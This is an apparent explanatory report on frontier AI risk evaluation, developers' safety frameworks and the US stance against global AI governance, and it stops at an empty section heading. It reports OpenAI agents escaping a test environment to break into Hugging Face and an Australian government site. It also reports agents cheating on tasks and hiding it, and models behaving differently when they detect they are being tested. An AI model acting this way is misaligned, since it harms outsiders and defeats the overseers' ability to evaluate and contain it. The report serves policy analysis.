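# International standards for evaluating frontier AI risk: the US position and the developers' proposals

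## What a risk evaluation measures and what a standard would fix

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The cutoff is a convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any model or system no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar twelve-month rule. Before releasing a model, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run risk evaluations, which are structured tests of whether the model can cause severe harm or help people cause it, and whether its safeguards hold.

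Each company has largely designed its own tests. Developers, governments and standards bodies have proposed replacing these with common standards. A standard is an agreed written specification of how to do or measure something, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The United States tests frontier models at home and joins some technical work abroad, but its government rejects a global regime for AI, meaning rules that bind many states and are set or enforced by an international body. Demand for common tests grew after July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the break-in renewed scrutiny of how developers evaluate their models.

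Most of the testing concerns four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, treats the first three as risks that arise at the frontier. In the first two, a model makes it easier for a person to do deliberate harm. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Automated AI research is a less direct danger, because a model that does the work of AI researchers could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone can build oversight for them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists it among the three threats that developers' policies most often cover. A California law, Senate Bill 53, sets its threshold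 for severe harm at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage.

### One evaluation, step by step

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI's short account, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes most of the steps in the evaluation.

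An evaluation begins with a risk scenario, such as an attacker who already has access to a company's network and directs a model to take it over. The evaluator uses the scenario to define precisely which ability to measure, then builds a set of tasks that test it. For this scenario, UK AISI used a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours.

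The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. UK AISI explicitly directed the model to attack and allowed it 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Other evaluators adjust prompts, add tools or train the model further. A model that refuses a dangerous request scores zero on an ability it may well have. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, calls for testing a version that almost never refuses. Too much tuning also makes results misleading. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to tune on one set of items and report results on another. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union.

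The evaluator then scores the attempts. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 tries and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The first figure measures how often the model completes the attack, and the second measures how far it gets on average. Ten tries is very few, so 3 successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that a later version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 tries.

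The score is limited evidence of what the model could do outside the laboratory. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems. Some models can also tell a test from real use, and may behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

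The developer usually carries out the last two steps. It compares the result with a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards, and then decides what to do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels: "High", which requires adequate safeguards before release, and "Critical", which also requires them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused the Astra work that did not meet tighter security rules while it continued testing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted on this uncertainty without having found that Astra had reached the Critical level, whereas a developer that waited for proof would have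 continued the work on the same evidence.

### One model, two verdicts

Suppose that a model succeeds on 8% of single attempts at a dangerous task, and that the developer must add safeguards once the success rate reaches 50%. Scored on single attempts, the model passes easily. Now let it try ten times and count the task as solved if any attempt works. The chance that all ten independent attempts fail is 0.92^10, or about 43%, so the chance of at least one success is

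1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 57%,

and the same model fails. The verdict flips at the ninth attempt (eight give 49%, nine give 53%). Evaluators call this kind of score pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

Each protocol suits a different risk scenario. The second fits an attacker who can retry easily and sees at once whether an exploit has worked. The first better fits an attacker who would alert the defenders with a single mistake. The right number of attempts, k, therefore depends on the scenario, and a 50% threshold means very little unless the standard also sets k.

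The arithmetic also depends on how the 8% is spread across tasks. If the model has an 8% chance of solving any task on each attempt, ten attempts raise its success rate to 57%. If it always solves 8 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 92, the rate stays at 8%. Real models fall somewhere between. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly within a single run. The gain from resubmission ranged from 6 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the evaluators told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 when they did not.

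Sampling error makes a result near a threshold even harder to interpret. If the 8% comes from 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be between 3.5% and 15%. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts would then be between roughly 30% and 81%, and the threshold falls in the middle of that range. A standard has to specify how many trials are enough and which end of the range to compare with the threshold.

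The computing budget can affect results as much as the number of attempts does. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, and the length of cyber tasks that the best models could finish with an 80% success rate rose from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. No model they tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. But McFadyen and colleagues found almost no benefit from larger budgets on a benchmark of medical conversations. They recommend reporting ability as a curve against the amount of computation used, because a score taken while the curve is still rising is only a lower bound.

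The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring criteria should be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings need not be, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do. For tests of dangerous ability, this suggests a standard that fixes the task, the scoring, the number of attempts, the budget, the feedback and the state of the safeguards. The standard would also specify how hard evaluators must try to get the best out of each model, without prescribing the prompt. That effort is the hard part to specify. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

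### What developers' safety frameworks share

For now, developers set the thresholds in safety frameworks, published policies in which they state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023.

The frameworks spread through a series of government summits. In November 2023, governments at Bletchley Park in Britain issued a declaration on the risks of frontier AI and commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks that set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it; four more joined later. Summits followed in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026.

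METR compared the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine specify when evaluations take place, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven include full elicitation, even though that step can decide whether a model passes.

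Agreement on having thresholds conceals a good deal of disagreement about what they are. The policies that METR compared include these on biological and chemical weapons (some also cover nuclear and radiological ones):

| Developer and level | What the model must do to reach it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give meaningful help to people with basic technical training in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
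| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon, critical threshold | Enable a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon reliably | Other public research and tools, such as internet search |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (version 2.2) | Significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy a weapon | No baseline in the wording |
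| xAI | Answer at least 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | A fixed rate |

xAI's number measures how often the model answers, which is partly a test of its safeguards, while the other four concern what the model could do for someone. The baselines matter as well. OpenAI's stays in 2021. Amazon's moves, because each improvement in public tools raises the bar that a new model must clear before it counts as dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contains a warning about this effect: with shifting baselines, total risk can climb without any single model appearing to add much. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that many thresholds leave open whether the user is a novice or an expert, and the same model can be harmless with one and dangerous with the other.

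OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depend on how much expected harm it adds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic had no cyber threshold in the February 2026 version of its safety framework.

The companies also test at different times. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full evaluation after a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements. Microsoft runs a first check at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Magic, a coding company, planned to set up its full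 system of dangerous-capability tests once its models reached 50% accuracy on a programming benchmark.

Parts of this description are already out of date. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February, and in August OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

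One way to make such thresholds comparable is to translate them into a common unit. Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm per year for misuse risks:

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attack attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. AI's contribution is the difference between this figure with the model and without it, summed over the different kinds of attack and adjusted for how openly the developer releases the model. The formula forces the question about repeated attempts into the open. If N counts single tries, P in the earlier example is 8%; if N counts campaigns of ten tries, it is 57%. But the inputs are weak. The cyber figures are illustrative assumptions resting on an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage that runs from 100 billion to a trillion dollars a year, and for biological weapons the researchers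 found too little evidence to set a number at all. The method is better at exposing hidden assumptions than at producing a threshold that a regulator could use tomorrow.

### Four questions about any standard

People debating international standards often treat four separate questions as one: who writes the standard, whether anyone must follow it, who recognises the results, and who verifies them.

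Who writes a standard does not determine whether it is legally binding. NIST is a government agency, but its guidance on benchmark evaluations is voluntary. Developers write their own safety frameworks, yet California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Without such a law, a company can change its commitments when it likes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's honesty about constraints in its new policy but raises the concern that other companies will use the policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

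Recognition means that one authority accepts a test, audit or certificate carried out or issued under another's rules. Two countries could adopt the same protocol but each still insist on running its own tests. They could also keep different protocols and accept each other's results, if each judged the other's protocol good enough.

Verification means that someone other than the developer checks whether the developer's claims about a model, test or safeguard are true. If a developer reports a success rate of 8%, an outsider needs the number of attempts, the settings and the logs to tell whether the test followed a good standard. A better standard does not by itself give outsiders access to those records. Anterola and colleagues also note that companies often rely on internal tests that nobody else can run.

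A government can give different answers to the four questions. It can refuse to be bound by international rules and still help write a test protocol, accept a foreign institute's results, or send its own evaluators to check a developer's claims.

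## The US government's case against a global regime

Since 2025, the US government has refused to put AI under any international authority. Its officials have explained why in speeches, many by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Their reasons count strongly against a binding international regulator but much less against a shared way of testing models.

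### How the position developed

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) traced the change of direction to the Paris summit of February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance tried to turn the discussion from safety to opportunity. In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, a strategy for winning the AI race. In the plan, the administration offered to support like-minded nations that work together on AI, but complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulations or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* quotes the passage.

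On 24 September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. Many of the other speakers wanted formal limits on military uses of AI, so the debate was more about weapons than about testing models (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A month later the US delegation told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that UN efforts to control AI were "counterproductive" and that AI governance must respect national sovereignty (United States, 2025, *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*).

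Kratsios gave the fullest version of the argument in New Delhi in February 2026. In June Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, described the White House as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", though willing to discuss some coordination. Later that month Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, called it a "myth" that AI governance would develop in the UN or in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China has proposed. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Landau was promoting a US alternative, a declaration on "AI opportunity" that more than 20 countries supported.

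At a G20 meeting around the start of September 2026, Kratsios asked governments to sign the Carolina Principles. Signatories would apply existing law to AI and write new rules only for situations existing law cannot handle. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* cites a Reuters report that China had signed, though China had not confirmed this.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also asked US officials to call the technology "superintelligence" in government documents, because "artificial" makes it "sound fake", according to MeriTalk. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he again opposed "any form of globalist regulation". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he also described the technology as having "some bad elements" that call for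 care. The wording of the refusal has hardly changed since 2025, but during 2026 the administration expanded the list of things it would do with other governments, especially China.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The day after Trump's speech, both sides of the argument attended a Security Council meeting on AI, which France had convened and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired. The Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025.

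Recent incidents made the meeting urgent. OpenAI's agents had broken into Delangue's company in July. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files.

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio argued for action by citing incidents in which AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. He said companies admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks, yet had no convincing technical solution and described themselves as locked in a race. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes a description of the threat as one "that none can contain alone". *UN Security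 Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI.

Amodei and Altman also asked governments to cooperate. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted better regulation, emergency response and work across borders. Kratsios replied that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand. He said the Council and similar bodies should share best practices so that countries could build their own capacity, and should not set up a "global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", in the version quoted by Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026).

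Five claims support the US position, and they differ a good deal in strength.

### Rules should answer to a national public

In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that governance must be local because it has to fit the needs of particular people. At the Security Council, the United States said that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans, and advised other governments to do the same for their own people. Voters can vote out legislators who regulate too much or too little, but they cannot remove the staff of an international body.

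There is good evidence that countries want different things from AI tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under a Chinese ministry, has issued an AI safety benchmark with a "sensitive politics" category that covers topics such as territorial sovereignty and major national policies. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) uses the benchmark to show that Chinese officials have so far seen model safety mainly as the security of the regime. If a common standard included this category, American developers would be asked to grade political speech that is lawful in the United States.

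The most serious objection to the US position is Bengio's, which concerns harm that crosses borders. Suppose a safeguard would cost one country's developers $10 billion and prevent $30 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over five countries. Legislators who answer only to their own voters would reject it, because only $6 billion of the benefit falls at home. If all five countries adopted the safeguard, each would pay $10 billion and avoid $30 billion of harm. The public in every country would therefore be better off under an agreement, even though each legislature serves its own voters faithfully when it rejects the safeguard alone.

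The Australian case shows the problem on a small scale. The OpenAI model entered parts of a Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, but Australians had no say in the rules under which an American company ran that exercise. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* makes the same point with worse cases, such as a pandemic caused by a pathogen that someone abroad designs with AI's help.

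However, Bengio's premise does not by itself show that a world regulator is needed. The five countries in the example need an agreement and a way to check that the others are keeping it, but each could pass its own law. The licensing Bengio asked for could also be national.

The UN was not asking for regulatory powers when Kratsios first attacked them in his September 2025 speech. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, replied that regulation would stay in sovereign jurisdictions and that the UN would offer platforms for cooperation. US officials could answer Gill with their worry about "drift", since a forum that only discusses rules today may try to set them later. But that is a forecast, and the officials have offered little evidence for it.

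### Central control slows adoption

In the New Delhi speech, Kratsios used nuclear power as his example of what could go wrong, describing it as a source of abundance that fear kept unused for decades. Helberg made a similar complaint about the European Union in April, telling an audience in Brussels that EU rules were pushing American companies away and that Europe's technological lag would take many years to reverse.

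The evidence for this claim is thin. No global regime for AI exists, so nobody can measure how one would affect adoption. Europe is the nearest comparison, but Helberg gives no figures for it in the remarks Nextgov reported. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because accidents as well as regulation turned the public against reactors.

Kratsios himself names other obstacles to adoption. In the United States, the main two are a lack of public trust and a lack of clear rules. Developing countries also lack money and technical skill. A respected common test could plausibly improve trust and clarity, but would have little effect, good or bad, on the shortages of money and skill. Kratsios gave public confidence as one reason for the new US initiative on standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

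A test of dangerous abilities also differs from a rule about how hospitals or banks may use AI, because the developer runs the test before release and a company that later adopts the model need not repeat it. The US preference for country-by-country rules could even defeat its own purpose here. If twenty governments each wrote and insisted on running a different test, a developer would have to pass all twenty to sell in those countries. One shared test, or an agreement to accept each other's results, would cost less.

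### Rivals would shape global rules

The Action Plan gives the example of Chinese companies that tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Wong and Fedasiuk add a list of Chinese proposals for global AI governance since 2023, and argue that the spread of Beijing's rules would make it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and more expensive for American ones to compete. China's diplomats do want the UN to have the leading role. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice minister of foreign affairs, told the Security Council so immediately after Kratsios spoke in 2025.

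This is evidence that China is trying to influence the rules. It is weaker evidence that China is succeeding, and weaker still when applied to standards for evaluating frontier AI risk. The two governments' values conflict on facial recognition and political content, but Chinese and American testers could in principle get the same answer about whether a model can take over a corporate network. They might still disagree about which results to publish or what level to call dangerous.

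Wong and Fedasiuk reach the opposite conclusion from the administration. They think it is short-sighted to stand aside while Beijing takes the lead, and want the United States to join multilateral frameworks so that its interests are taken into account. They argue that Beijing gains diplomatically even if its engagement has been more performance than substance. They also warn that cheap open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, may entrench Chinese standards simply through use, which US refusals at the UN cannot prevent.

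The administration's answer is to set norms through the market. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that "the gold standard in AI is made in America" and offered to export American systems on good terms. Those exports could well limit China's influence over which products people buy. But exports would not determine how testers in Britain or Japan measure whether those products are dangerous, and if American experts don't help choose the method, others will choose it without them.

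### Attention to speculative risk protects incumbents

Kratsios argued in New Delhi that a policy focused on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, entrenches incumbents and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. Incumbents have an advantage because testing takes up a smaller share of their revenue. If a full set of risk evaluations cost $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on testing, while a newcomer with $50 million would spend 10%.

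Requiring the tests only from developers of frontier models would reduce the problem, since most of them can afford the tests. But a one-year cutoff for frontier models could still cover a small company that has caught up cheaply.

Leading developers are also among those asking for rules. At the G20 meeting, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, urged governments to set up safety testing. That fits the suspicion that large companies welcome rules they can comply with more easily than their competitors can. But TechRadar's reporter noted that lighter regulation would probably suit the same companies, so their interests do not settle the question.

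Delangue's testimony offers another kind of evidence for the US claim. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, which were meant to prevent misuse but made the tools less useful to a victim. No global body imposed those restrictions, though, and a good test of safeguards could measure how often they block defenders as well as how often they block attackers.

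The word "speculative" is the weak part of the claim, and it was easier to defend in February 2026 than after July. OpenAI's agents did break into another company. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed uncontrolled AI agents among the risks that the United States discussed with China, along with cyber and biological threats from non-state groups. Asked about executives who fear losing control of their models, Bessent replied, "Well, then they should slow down." The administration can no longer treat rogue agents as imaginary when it is negotiating about them with its main rival.

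Larger catastrophes remain uncertain. allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* quotes Bengio's modest claim that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The lack of a guarantee is a reason to test even without a prediction of disaster, because testing is how anyone would find out whether the danger is speculative.

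### US measures already suffice

At the Security Council in September 2026, Kratsios said the United States had worked with developers on testing new capabilities, set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses. He concluded that this record gave no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structures". Trump told the General Assembly that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely.

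The best support for this claim is geographic. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador and a co-chair of the UN's dialogue on AI governance, pointed out in July that frontier developers are concentrated in two countries. Most of the leading ones are American, so the US government can regulate them without other countries' agreement.

Bessent, a member of Trump's cabinet, told Axios that Chinese models offer 80% or 90% of the power of American ones, "without guardrails that can be imported anywhere in the world". If he is right, US measures can delay the spread of a dangerous ability only by the number of months between the best American model and a comparable Chinese one that anyone can download. Bengio makes the same argument.

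US measures also have gaps at home. Brown reports that the government's reviews of new models are voluntary, though the administration reserves the right to intervene if a company proceeds despite safety concerns. The break-ins at Hugging Face and in Australia both began inside an American company while it was training or testing its own models. The measures of mid-2026 were therefore not enough to keep an American developer's tests from harming outsiders, though this does not prove that an international regulator would have done better.

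### What the government refuses and what it accepts

Kratsios does not oppose all regulation. He invites other countries to legislate ("You should do the same for your people"), although the Carolina Principles call for them to do so sparingly. The US government rejects any international body with authority over AI, but it has left room for several forms of cooperation that don't involve such authority.

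Helberg named cyber threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes as "real-world harms" on which the United States might coordinate with allies. In June 2026 this coordination was still under discussion, and Helberg said the administration had not decided where the talks would lead. The agent standards that Kratsios announced in New Delhi are to be "industry-led, open, and secure". Bessent went furthest on testing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in prepared remarks on 10 November, Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release.

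| Activity | US position | Speaker or document |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over AI for an international body | Refused | Kratsios, September 2025 to September 2026; Trump, September and November 2026 |
| New regulatory systems only for AI | Discouraged, except for novel problems | Carolina Principles, September 2026 |
| Coordination with allies on "real-world harms" | Under discussion, undecided | Helberg, June 2026 |
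| Sharing best practices through UN bodies | Accepted | Kratsios, September 2026 |
| Industry-led standards for AI agents | Promoted by the US government | Kratsios, February 2026 |
| Channel with China for AI incidents | Agreed | Joint announcements, September 2026 |
| Exchange with China on testing before release | Expected | Bessent, November 2026 |

None of the accepted items requires the United States to act after a bad test result. Exchanging testing methods would not commit it to accepting a foreign tester's results either.

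### The incident channel with China

The agreement with China is the most concrete of these arrangements, and the talks behind it began with misuse. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations discussed guardrails at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 and planned a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. By September, the talks between Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, had moved on to how the two countries could warn each other about incidents. Bessent thought Beijing had underestimated its own open models until one of them, Kimi, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

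Trump and Xi Jinping created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents at the White House on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping it under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

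In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own large developers report serious incidents for such a channel to work. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo suggested that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

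The Hugging Face break-in would resemble Triolo's trigger if the victim were Chinese, but it might fall short of Chan's. Until the governments choose a trigger, each could believe in good faith that it had nothing to report. EconoTimes reports that, as of 17 November, they had not published a threshold, named who would staff the channel or explained what should follow an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

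At the Shenzhen summit that week, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement records the agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

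The channel is modest, but it weakens the claim that rules must be purely domestic. To work, it would need a common definition of a serious incident and probably a duty on American companies to report one, and both would result from an understanding with a foreign government. Washington evidently accepts this when it negotiates the terms itself with one other state and no international body supervises the result.

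### Binding rules and voluntary standards

Most of the US argument has some force against a global regulator with binding powers. Such a body would take decisions away from national voters, could add delay, and would give China a say over American companies. Bengio's objection shows that states need some agreement, but not that they must hand authority to a regulator.

Unlike a global regime, a voluntary test protocol leaves legislatures free to write it into law, change it or ignore it, and no central body controls its adoption. It also costs small developers less because they can decline the test, though some cost remains because customers and insurers may come to expect it.

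The claim about domestic measures even supports the protocol. A government that relies on its own testing needs sound methods, and Kratsios wants NIST to supply them so that "we're all talking the same language around how you do an eval" (quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Science Chief*). He was speaking about American testing, but sound measurement methods are also sound in Britain, and developers would benefit from using the same ones in both countries.

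The US government's fear of rival influence extends to voluntary standards. The Action Plan criticized, among other things, "codes of conduct", which are often voluntary, and standards for facial recognition. In New Delhi, Kratsios contrasted the American approach with "imposing global standards" and warned countries against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic". Voluntary standards can also become binding, because governments may copy them into law or require them in contracts. A company may then have to follow a standard that its own country had little part in writing.

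That is a reason to care about who writes a standard and how, and so to insist on industry experts, open procedures and a narrow technical scope, or to keep the work out of the UN. It does not justify staying away, because an absent government has the least control over how the text turns into firm requirements. The administration seems to recognize this, since it has started its own initiative on agent standards and expects to compare testing methods with China, the rival whose influence it fears most.

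The US position is hardest to apply to an arrangement between these two, in which an international group of experts writes a common test and each country makes it mandatory under its own law. Kratsios's principle that each people should govern itself permits this arrangement, because national legislatures would keep their authority and there would be no world regulator. The Carolina Principles' presumption against new AI rules counts against it, unless a government judges that frontier models pose a problem existing law cannot handle.

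## How the United States tests frontier models at home

Kratsios told the Security Council that American measures were enough. Most of them depend on agreement between the government and a few companies, which may show officials a model before releasing it. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department forced a company to withdraw two models within hours.

### Early access under the June order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its testing provisions concern only cyberattacks. The order gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for early access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as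 "covered frontier models".

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If it will be, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which it chooses with officials. That release can come well before the public release. Under section 3(c) of the order, none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

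An earlier draft allowed 90 days. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and a technology investor, called the cut "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying releases. Sacks also understood the order to apply only to models with a marked jump in cyber ability, such as Mythos, not to every new version. The shorter window leaves evaluators less time for elicitation.

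According to Just Security, the main weakness is that a voluntary scheme cannot bind an unwilling developer. Its timing is also a problem, because a review shortly before release can come too late to prevent accidents during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and US allies were among those waiting to read the final version. The order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, though an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

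The secrecy drew criticism from opposite sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's policy.

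Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers, and perhaps attackers, could learn from a published cyber test what to practise. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may review dangerous models before release but argues that they can publish the threshold and keep the method secret. Export rules for encryption have long worked this way, with a public limit on key length. The comparison is only partly apt, because anyone can count the bits in a key, whereas a developer could learn little from a threshold for hacking ability without the test protocol. De Mooy also suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, which is more practical because developers would at least know whether to expect a review.

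### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, has its own agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the work as pre-release evaluations and research on what frontier models can do and how to secure them.

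The June order divided responsibility for testing among several security agencies, including the NSA, as the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out. It did not put CAISI in charge. This affects other countries, whose evaluators can read and criticize NIST's published guidance on testing but not a classified benchmark. They also cannot easily compare their own results with such a benchmark.

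### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

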